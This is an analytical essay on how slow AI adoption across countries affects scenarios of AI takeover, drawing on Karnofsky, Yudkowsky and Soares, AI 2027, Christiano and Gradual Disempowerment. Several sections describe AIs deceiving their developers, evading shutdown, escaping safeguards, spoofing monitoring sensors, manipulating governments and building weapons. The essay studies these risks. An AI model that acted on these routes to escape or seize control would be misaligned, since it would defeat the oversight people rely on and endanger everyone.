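Price is less of a barrier to trying AI than to using it heavily, because most chatbots have a free version. A standard $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, which is about 0.4% of output per person in Germany, nearly 10% in India and more than 100% in Burundi, where output per person is $193. This may help explain why heavy use is so much more unequal than light use. Cheaper models will help, but phones and data plans won't match the models' 13-fold yearly fall in price.

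The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* discusses "small AI", which can run over basic phones. Such a service might answer a farmer's question about blight without a smartphone or a subscription, which would avoid several of these barriers. Microsoft's count probably wouldn't include it, since it tracks visits to a list of well-known AI products. This would still be light use, because a country could have such a helpline in every village without using any AI in its banks or ministries.

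### Data centres and robots

The share of a country's people who use AI has little to do with how many AI chips and data centres the country hosts. This hardware is concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States, yet the share of people who use AI is more than twice as high in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore as in the United States. Microsoft's table measures use, so a Zambian student who starts using ChatGPT raises Zambia's figure even though the country gains no servers.

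Robots are spreading much more slowly than chatbots. General Motors began using the first industrial robot in 1961, but most countries still have very few. *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), puts the number of robots in Chinese factories at around 2 million. China, Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany together installed about four-fifths of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. In the United States, installations rose by 11% in 2025, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). That is fast for heavy machinery but much slower than the growth of ChatGPT.

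Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, North America 204 and Asia 131. Even in Western Europe, there were nearly 40 factory workers for each robot. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a fixed movement, and a language model couldn't simply take them over and use them for other tasks. In nearly every country, an AI would still need people to build, move or repair things.

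### AI beside earlier technologies

The crude comparison that put Vietnam 14 years behind the United States in personal computers also works for AI. AI adoption in the South reached 16.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The North was at 22.9% a year earlier and has since gained about six points a year. If it grew at the same pace before then, it passed 16.2% in the first half of 2024, which puts the South about two years behind. The true lag can't be much more than three and a half years, because ChatGPT was only released in November 2022.

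AI use is growing more slowly in the South, though. At its recent pace of about three points a year, the South would need four years to reach the North's current level. That pace is an average over billions of people, and some countries are slower. Cambodia gained 1.1 points between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and at that speed it would take well over a decade to match today's North.

Microsoft's figure for intensity of use in the South, 56% of the Northern level, is within the range of earlier technologies and above the average of roughly 36% that Comin and Mestieri's estimates imply for countries outside the West. But this figure only counts people. On measures closer to volume of use, such as Anthropic's, the gap looks at least as wide as it was for telephones or cars. It is also too soon to tell a late start from permanently lower use. A country two years behind on a technology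 less than four years old will look far behind in use as well, even if it later catches up completely.

Countries get access to AI within months to a few years of each other, compared with decades for most earlier technologies, but the gap in how heavily they use it looks much like the gap for those technologies. Someone in Phnom Penh with a laptop and decent English can use nearly the same models as someone in Oslo, for helpful or harmful purposes, but offices in Phnom Penh are much less likely to depend on a model than offices in Oslo.

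## Takeovers that begin in a few data centres

The heaviest users of AI work at the companies that build it. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. A few months earlier, fewer than one in five working-age people worldwide had used a generative AI product, by Microsoft's estimate.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects more figures of this kind. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help, were working at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour.

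AI now writes almost all of these companies' code, but people still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model. They see very little of the work in between. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts of AI activity, or about 100,000 a week. Staff read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

The companies also use models that nobody outside can use. An earlier Apollo paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies developing them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies now acknowledge that their most advanced systems are the agents they use internally. A takeover by an unreleased model would start before the model's launch, when Norway would have no more access to it than Cambodia.

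Governments might not know about it either. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that current rules don't clearly separate exempt research from regulated deployment, so a company could rely on a powerful system every day without the duties that apply to releasing one. The system's work can also be sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists model evaluation, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure among the tasks that matter most.

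Pistillo and colleagues worry about a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. If it were given a company's research to do, it could pass its goals on to its successors and spoil the tests that would reveal those goals. They see a "significant chance" that a company will eventually hand its research to such an AI without knowing it, though this is their judgement and not a measured probability. An AI that secretly controlled a laboratory would still have to extend its control to the rest of the world.

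### Hundreds of millions of copies

In a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how AIs might overthrow humanity. He doesn't address whether they would want to. He thinks that AIs no more capable than a human working remotely would be dangerous enough, because there could be so many of them, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI vastly more intelligent than any person.

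His estimate uses the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that a human-level AI needs 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 a second to run:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The hardware used to train the model could therefore do about 300 million years of the model's work in the time training took. That equals about 300 million copies running at once if training took a year, or over a billion if it took three months. Karnofsky notes that several hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Three hundred million copies would be about ten thousand times as many as Anthropic's 30,000 agents.

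The number is so large because the assumed training run is 10^30 operations, which would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of the world's yearly output. If human-level AI needed only a hundredth as much training, the hardware used for it could run about 3 million copies for a year, not many more than the number of people in the US armed forces. A group that size could do a great deal of research or hacking, but it would need much more hardware to rival humanity in numbers. Karnofsky expects AIs to increase their numbers by earning money, renting servers and learning to run more copies on each server.

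Running 300 million copies would be easier than finding work for them. A company that took on even a million new employees would need to decide what each one does and who checks their work. Research that can be split into independent pieces might go quickly, but a new medicine or machine would still need prototypes, factories, trials and approval, while competitors lobbied against it. The company might also have only six months to two years before a rival had similar AI.

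Governments would probably step in during that time and put the AIs to work on weapons, surveillance and the control of resources. This makes the fast commercial roll-out that Karnofsky describes less likely, but it doesn't rule out a takeover. A state might build a hardened research site with its own power supply, which is close to what the AIs in his account need next.

AIs attempting a takeover from a few data centres would be vulnerable, because people who realised what was happening could attack the data centres or switch them off. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would want at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without fear of shutdown. They might get one through human allies, by deceiving the company whose servers they already use, or through a deal with a government. They would have to do this before their intentions became obvious.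 They would then build up their strength at the headquarters until they could defeat everyone else, by using military equipment or biological weapons or by disabling other people's computers.

An AI takeover that began in a few data centres would need power and chips, so its headquarters would probably be in a country that already has plenty of both, rather than one without data centres. But low use of AI would not protect a country from the attack that followed.

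### Slow adoption and "dry tinder"

Karnofsky expects people to spread AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps even to robots and military drones, but he doesn't think the danger depends on this. In a second version of his story, people deliberately limit human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power, and he considers this in many ways more dangerous. He describes the situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," because a single AI that escaped could copy itself onto all the unused capacity, with few other AIs competing for it.

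If he is right, slow adoption makes a takeover easier, but only if it leaves hardware that can run the model and isn't already running advanced AI. That happens only where people build data centres and then hold back from using them. Most countries with low AI use haven't built the data centres. If Burundi takes thirty years to adopt AI, idle chips won't pile up there in the meantime. The unused hardware would be in the United States, China and the few other countries with large data centres, and slow adoption elsewhere would add almost nothing to it.

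Even in those countries, there may be little idle hardware of the right kind, because companies that compete for chips usually use the ones they get. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra notes that AI companies are already straining the capacity of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

However, hardware that is busy with other work can be reassigned. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes a leading company that uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its best model and another quarter for experiments. If an AI could use all of the company's hardware to run copies, there would be more than 4 million of them. Most of the computing power for a first rogue system could therefore be inside the laboratory that made it, whatever the rest of the world did. Karnofsky's estimate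 of 300 million copies also assumes that the AIs take over the hardware used to train them.

The number of AIs that the world's computers can run could also grow without anyone building more computers. To the extent that the 13-fold yearly fall in cost that Epoch AI estimated comes from better software, an old server that can't run a human-level model today might run several copies of one in a few years. If the world limited the use of AI but let the research continue, the danger would build up in the way Karnofsky describes, though much less if the research slowed too.

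His point about rivals is less secure. Karnofsky answers the objection that many AIs in many hands would keep one another in check by saying that this wouldn't help if the AIs had goals different from ours and cooperated against us. But in that case the AIs missing from a slow-adopting world would have been the rogue system's allies, and people are safer without them. Slow adoption is more dangerous only if those AIs would have resisted the rogue one, or at least kept the servers busy. Nobody yet knows how to make AIs reliably loyal, so it is hard to say which would happen.

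The risk also depends on why a country has been slow to adopt AI. A government that deliberately restricted human-level AI would presumably monitor who rented large amounts of computing power. Karnofsky thinks a rogue system could look like an ordinary trading business, which is plausible if nobody is checking. His scenario is most worrying for a country with many data centres and weak security, where people use little AI because they aren't interested in it.

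### The Sable story

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable. In passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's maker, Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to solve mathematical problems. If each step of its reasoning were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think as much.

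Kraus (2025) outlines what happens next in the story in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare. Sable gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and uses them to cover the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

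The story involves some deployment, since hundreds of companies adopt Sable early and use it uncritically, but they are a tiny part of the world economy. Sable needs only a few laboratories, because the disease spreads by itself from there. It doesn't need any government's help, but it does need governments not to notice what it is doing. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks, and nobody suspects that an AI caused the plague, even though the plague lasts for years.

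Sable avoids any adoption lag mainly because its microscopic factories copy themselves. Kraus doubts that they would be easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans. Without them, Sable would need ordinary robots or people to keep its power stations and chip factories running. In their debate, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

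Kraus also objects that the rest of the world hardly changes while Sable becomes so capable. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus was right about regulation. The hypothesis was a famous open problem until November 2026, when AI helped to prove it, and by then California already had a law, SB 53, that covers loss of human control over frontier systems, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes.

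He is less convincing when he writes that Galvanic does no real safety testing. In the book, the company diligently trains its AIs not to escape and has checked its methods on earlier models. Those methods fail because Sable has begun to think in a way the earlier models didn't. A company that reads one transcript in a million could plausibly miss that change.

Sable also has some abilities that current models lack, such as thinking as a single mind across all 200,000 chips. AI in Context, a video project of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made its own version of the scenario that instead uses many separate copies of something closer to today's models. Its writers think more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a takeover.

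### AI 2027 and its need for robots

*AI 2027* has two endings, and the takeover happens in the one where an American company, OpenBrain, keeps racing against a Chinese rival. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models to itself throughout 2027 and sells a weaker, cheaper one from July. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models only before external deployment, so officials in London don't find out what the company is running internally.

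By December 2027, OpenBrain's latest AI, Agent-5, is better than any human at almost everything and secretly serves the goals of the AI that designed it. It could perhaps stage a coup immediately, but this would be risky because people could still "pull the plug". Even an AI far more capable than people, running in the world's largest data centres, needs others to adopt it, so Agent-5 spends the next two years getting itself adopted.

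In the AI 2027 scenario, senior American officials come to depend on advice from an AI called Agent-5, which the public can also use by mid-2028. Agent-5 persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI designs the factories and directs the people who build them. By the end of 2028 these zones produce a million robots a month. At that rate, two months' output would equal the roughly 2 million robots in Chinese factories today.

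In 2029 the two AIs agree on a joint successor, and more zones open around the world. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

*AI 2027* puts humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control at the end of 2027, two and a half years before AI starts killing people. At that point, few people outside a small American circle have used Agent-5. A country that kept all AI out of its ministries would still lose control of its future at the same time as everyone else, because the takeover depends on adoption in Washington, Beijing and the factories they sponsor.

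The slow diffusion of past technologies is a good reason to doubt this part of the story. In late 2026, the fictional Pentagon adopts AI slowly because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. Less than two years later, it lets Agent-5 run much of its weapons programme. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the change to fear of China, and compare the new factories to the conversion of industry during the Second World War. Governments have made such conversions in wartime, but with managers and workers who already knew how to run a factory. Most factories that adopted electricity in peacetime took decades to reorganise around it.

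The dates are also only one possibility. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they describe for 2027 could happen up to about five times faster or slower. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they accepted that the details were unlikely to come true because a detailed story can still be useful to think through. A slower version would leave more time to install defences, and the main criticism of the ending concerns those defences.

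### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes that criticism in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He points out that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If such cures are possible, he argues, people should also have much better protection against a pandemic by 2030.

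Buterin gives rough numbers for slowing an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to immunity might cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. A disease that would otherwise pass from each patient to 15 others would then pass to fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. The factors are guesses, and Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position.

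The defences work only if local authorities control their own security, the leading AI cannot disable that security remotely, and the AI does not persuade people that defence is unnecessary. Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so he wants capable AI to spread widely.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied to Vitalik Buterin in a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that nobody in the story has learned how to make an AI loyal to people, so no trustworthy AI can build the defences, and the AIs that could build them have reasons not to. He also thinks a loyal AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. But he grants that longer timelines would leave more room for defence, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story.

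Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, replied that six months matters little if it takes years to build physical infrastructure and complete a takeover. The dates in *AI 2027* support his point, since the leading AI takes two and a half years to go from political influence to mass killing. A loyal rival six months behind would have most of that time to install its defences. The larger disagreement is therefore about whether the rival would be loyal. If the second-best AI is also misaligned, as it is in the story, its closeness to the leader doesn't help people.

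Slow diffusion also weakens Buterin's argument that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters in our buildings. Someone has to buy air filters, sensors and tests, fit them and keep them working in millions of buildings. That might happen by 2030 in a country with a capable AI, money and plenty of electricians, but in a country without them, the filters could take as long to arrive as electricity did, and come long after an attack in 2030.

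### What the scenarios need

In the table, "lag" includes delays in adopting AI, in building machines and in turning a design into something that works.

| Scenario | Places it must reach | Physical tools it needs | Lag that could slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, wide roll-out | A headquarters safe from shutdown, then the armed forces and computer systems of its opponents | Servers, power, factories, and robots or other weapons | Slow roll-out in companies and armies; slow construction of factories |
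| Karnofsky, slow adoption | Poorly secured or rentable servers, mostly in countries with large data centres; then the same targets as above | Spare hardware able to run the model, later a headquarters and weapons | Slow building of data centres; low use of AI elsewhere makes little difference |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, Sable | Galvanic's servers, other servers to run its stolen copy, and a few biology laboratories; then everywhere, through disease and self-copying factories | Laboratory equipment, then microscopic factories | Slow invention and testing of the factories; lags in the target countries make little difference |
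| *AI 2027*, race ending | The American and Chinese governments, armed forces and industry by 2028; new zones around the world by late 2029; everyone by mid-2030 | About a million new robots a month, factories, drones and biological weapons | Slow adoption by the two governments and their armed forces; slow robot production |

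## Takeovers that work through widespread use of AI

People could also lose control by gradually handing over their work and decisions to AI, even if no AI attacks or deceives them. This can happen only where people use AI widely, so slow adoption should protect a country better against this kind of takeover than against one that begins in a few data centres.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because no economy or state has ever been able to run without people. This need for people protects them, but it is easy to overlook because it has always existed. A government that ruins its workers loses tax revenue, and one that turns on its soldiers' families may lose its army.

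The paper describes how AI could remove society's reliance on people, beginning with work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and when the paper was written, pay for labour had stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. The two are connected because most people spend what they earn. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns or controls the AI, and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, but AI might do the new tasks better too. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't.

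AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. States that live off oil revenue instead of taxes, which political scientists call rentier states, need their citizens less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies would be in the same position. Governments also avoid provoking crowds, in part because soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire, but automated weapons would probably fire when ordered.

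Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually read most content, such a belief could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another would shift the problem from one to the other. For example, if a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities.

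AI systems could gain control through widespread use without any of them aiming for it. Bales's definition of takeover would exclude this, but it counts as a takeover in the wider sense if that control lasts.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual takeover assume uninterrupted technological progress. The longer a takeover takes, the more likely a war, a financial crisis or a political backlash is to interrupt it. An interruption would most help countries that had kept clerks and mechanics who could still do the work themselves.

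### Christiano's failure stories

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI will make trial and error far more powerful, which will help much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are hard to measure. For example, a police force could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, and some of the reduction might come from discouraging reports. At first people would notice and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

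In the second half of Paul Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like", some AIs learn to seek influence, because behaving well in training is a good way to get it. They cooperate until the world depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and the AIs stop cooperating. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand this without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

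A low-adoption country would already have that independence. Its courts and water pumps might keep working while other countries' failed. But the influence-seeking AIs would still exist afterwards, and Christiano thinks people probably couldn't get rid of them.

His later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) assumes that alignment is harder than he expects and that society handles AI more competently. Automated factories build more automated factories, and people can judge them only by their results. People monitor the machines with cameras, auditors and other AI systems, and train AI systems to avoid actions that would later register as problems. Eventually the machines take over the sensors, make them show perfect results forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

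No country in Christiano's story declines to automate. He writes that while people could still shut the factories down, a country that did so alone would be accepting "military irrelevance". American officials fear that even a few years' delay behind China would make their country irrelevant. This argument is about great powers and has less force for Burundi, which has no military lead to lose.

The story's account of individuals who keep their distance from automation is more relevant to Burundi. Most people stay well clear of the new automated economy, but drones still fly wherever the law allows. Once it becomes hard to trace a drone to its owner, every city needs automated defences against drones that would otherwise come to steal, kidnap and extort. Christiano adds that people would work very hard to fix this before it became so terrifying. In the story, new rules do make attacks traceable,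 but nobody really understands how the rules work, and places that never wanted automation end up relying on it for protection.

### The case for protection by delay

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reasons to think that there will be time to prevent such takeovers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. One reason he gives is that slow adoption also slows AI's improvement. He argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from real work, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, AI can't become good enough to replace most workers until firms use it widely, which they won't do until it is reliable.

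The slides also report that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that 11% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12% did in 2024. Doctors have to consider malpractice suits and professional codes, so they are unlikely to hand their patients over to a chatbot just because a better one comes out. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but they show that people can try a tool without relying on it much.

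An organisation that hands over one task at a time can notice when something fails and take the task back. Narayanan also predicts that most human work will become telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. If employers need people for that, workers keep their wages and bargaining power, and gradual disempowerment stops at its first step.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that employers will need human supervisors for long, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. Evidence from AI companies supports this, since Anthropic's staff read very few of even the transcripts that its monitors flag. Hospitals have more reason to keep checking AI's work, because they can be taken to court if they stop. How long employers keep human supervisors may therefore depend on whether the law in their industry makes careless delegation more expensive than supervision.

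The usual argument against holding back on AI is that competitors will pull ahead. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects states that put on the brakes to "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". The history of technology supports only part of this. For two centuries, competition has left countries that adopt less technology with lower incomes, but it hasn't eliminated low adoption. A poor country could go on using little AI for a long time, though it would lose international influence.

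Another reply is that past adoption speeds reflect how fast people could install technology. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI systems write code and help to fit AI into new fields. People still did most of this work when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. OpenAI was sending engineers to work with the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that recommend how to apply pesticides. AI could probably take over much of that work, given how much code it already writes. The gain might be largest in poor countries, where a lack of skills is one of the main obstacles to adoption. Countries without enough power lines would still have to build them, and parliaments would still have to pass the necessary laws.

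Suppliers can also change what their customers use without waiting for each customer to decide. "AI as Normal Technology" reports that almost a year after ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically. The paper cites the low figure as evidence of slow adoption, but the later rise is evidence that a supplier can quickly remove a barrier to adoption. This is harder to do with a tax office than with an individual user, unless the office already rents its software.

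### What would settle the disagreement

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, rejects the comparison with earlier technologies. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people at virtually everything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys such a system within the next decade. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI would have to learn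 from the real world and couldn't come straight out of a laboratory. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

A test that produces a result only when strong AGI arrives is little use for planning. Both sides wanted measurements that would show earlier which future was coming, and were still developing them. Some of their shared expectations now look wrong. They thought that AI would mostly remain a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, and that in early 2029 it still wouldn't be discovering new science independently. By late 2026, AI companies were running thousands of agents on long tasks, and AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

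Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their argument never relied on AI capabilities ceasing to improve. They wrote in AI as Normal Technology that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view concerns what happens after the breakthrough. Better evidence would be how much work and authority organisations hand over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. If those numbers stayed low in the leading economies while AI kept improving, slow diffusion would be having the effect Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

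### Learning from the countries that go first

A country that adopts a technology late can learn from what happens in other countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. A late adopter of AI could see which systems make bad medical decisions and which suppliers are hard to leave, and it could buy models after other users had found their worst faults.

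Countries can learn from each other's AI failures when people can see them. If an AI wrongly stops thousands of pensions, there will be complaints and court cases, and officials in other countries will hear about them. But if the officials who run a pension system slowly stop understanding it, there will be no complaints or court cases for other countries to hear about.

Early evidence from the leading countries could even be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. They also expect the milder kind of disempowerment to come with fast growth, less crime and better public services. A government ten years behind would see the leaders' gains before the harms appeared, and might reasonably decide to adopt AI faster.

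Well-run countries might provide the fewest warnings of a takeover. Christiano points out in *What failure looks like* that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. By the time the danger was obvious, the countries that adopted AI first might be unable to act on it. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees, about a dozen for every person alive. Together, these AIs would be much more powerful than humanity and could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. A late adopter could still refuse to follow, but it couldn't restore the other countries' control.

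A low-adoption country would also have to remain able to refuse AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take. If students in the country stop training as accountants for that reason, it may have no choice but to use AI accountants by the time it has seen how they perform elsewhere.

### A copper exporter with imported software

Imagine a country where few people or offices use AI. It exports clothing and copper to heavily automated economies, and it rents the software for its tax and pension systems from a foreign company. Kulveit and colleagues discuss countries that forgo AI only briefly, warning that the most powerful economies may then be the ones whose people have the least power. Their reasoning can be applied to this country one lever at a time:

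| What gives people influence | If the country itself adopts little AI |
|---|---|
| Soldiers and police can refuse orders | Holds, unless the government buys automated weapons or surveillance |
| The country needs its farmers, nurses and teachers | Holds |
| Clothing workers can strike | Weakens once foreign buyers can get clothes from automated factories |
| The government needs people's taxes | Weakens if copper revenue replaces them |
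| Voters can change policy | Weakens if only the software supplier can carry out the change |
| People's spending shapes what firms make | Holds for local food and services; weakens for imports |
| People form opinions through their own media | Weakens as AI-made and AI-selected content reaches their phones |
| The country has a say in world affairs | Weakens as its share of world output and military power shrinks |

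Copper has the least obvious effect, which is to make the government richer and less dependent on its people. Suppose the government raises 100 units of revenue: 60 from taxes on wages and shopping, 25 from the clothing industry and 15 from copper. Automated factories abroad then take most of the clothing orders, which cuts clothing revenue to 5, and job losses cut revenue from wages and shopping to 50. Meanwhile, the automated economies need copper for data centres and robots, so copper revenue quadruples to 60. Total revenue rises to 115, and copper's share of it rises from 15% to 52%. Other countries' automation has turned the government into something like a rentier state, and it can now afford the surveillance equipment that would weaken the first lever in the table.

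Owning the copper might not give the country much power abroad either, because a mine is worth a lot only while its owner can defend it and buyers can't easily go elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Pension software could bring AI into the state without anyone deciding to adopt it. If the supplier adds a model that judges claims, every pensioner will depend on AI, though the number of people who say in surveys that they use AI would barely change. Apart from security flaws, the danger is that a new minister, elected on a promise to change the pension rules, finds that nobody in the ministry knows how the current ones work. A country can prevent this fairly cheaply by keeping its own copy of the records, training some staff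 to process claims by hand, and including a right to leave in the contract.

AI-generated media are harder to keep out because they arrive by phone. People in this country would encounter them at about the same time as everyone else, with no early adopters to learn from. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam and online propaganda, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI will produce subtler versions faster than people can adapt. A small national language would help as long as AI companies' products worked badly in it.

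### How much time delay buys

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano guesses that it would take 3 to 30 years to get from a world that seems "kind of weird" to one that AI has completely transformed, depending partly on where one starts counting. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts a 50% chance on people gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. These are personal judgements, but both ranges are short compared with the time poor countries have taken to use new technologies heavily.

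A low-adoption country could therefore still have human soldiers, officials and farmers after humans had lost control of the leading economies. Its people would keep much of their power over one another, perhaps for decades, but lose their influence over the climate, world trade and what the automated economies did next. They would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense before they had automated much themselves. If the automated economies then competed for the country's land and energy, its people might lose their local power too.

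Slow adoption would help much more in the leading economies than elsewhere. A delay in Cambodia would give the United States and China no extra time, but if those two countries took thirty years over a change that might have taken three, every country would gain that time, including those with no AI of their own. Christiano thinks his story would be "significantly less scary" if it unfolded much more slowly, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems, though they would still have to solve them. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, which work much less well if only some countries adopt them.

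## How a technological lead becomes power over countries that lag

A country that automates slowly may keep its human soldiers and officials, but they may face an opponent with much better technology. In past centuries, countries in that position often lost, so slow adoption could make a takeover easier.

### Small forces and large empires

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) describes three men who won large territories with very few soldiers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he took the capital of the Aztecs, whose empire had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years up to 1513, usually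 with about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary but not enough. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men still died in battle. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave a few months later, he adds that the guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same weapons and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Portuguese had been taking African ports for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy what had worked for Cortés.

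Local allies did most of the fighting for the Spanish. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside at least 80,000 native warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war, and some Inca generals helped him take the capital, Cuzco. Kokotajlo concludes that conquest is largely diplomacy. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so an invader doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined.

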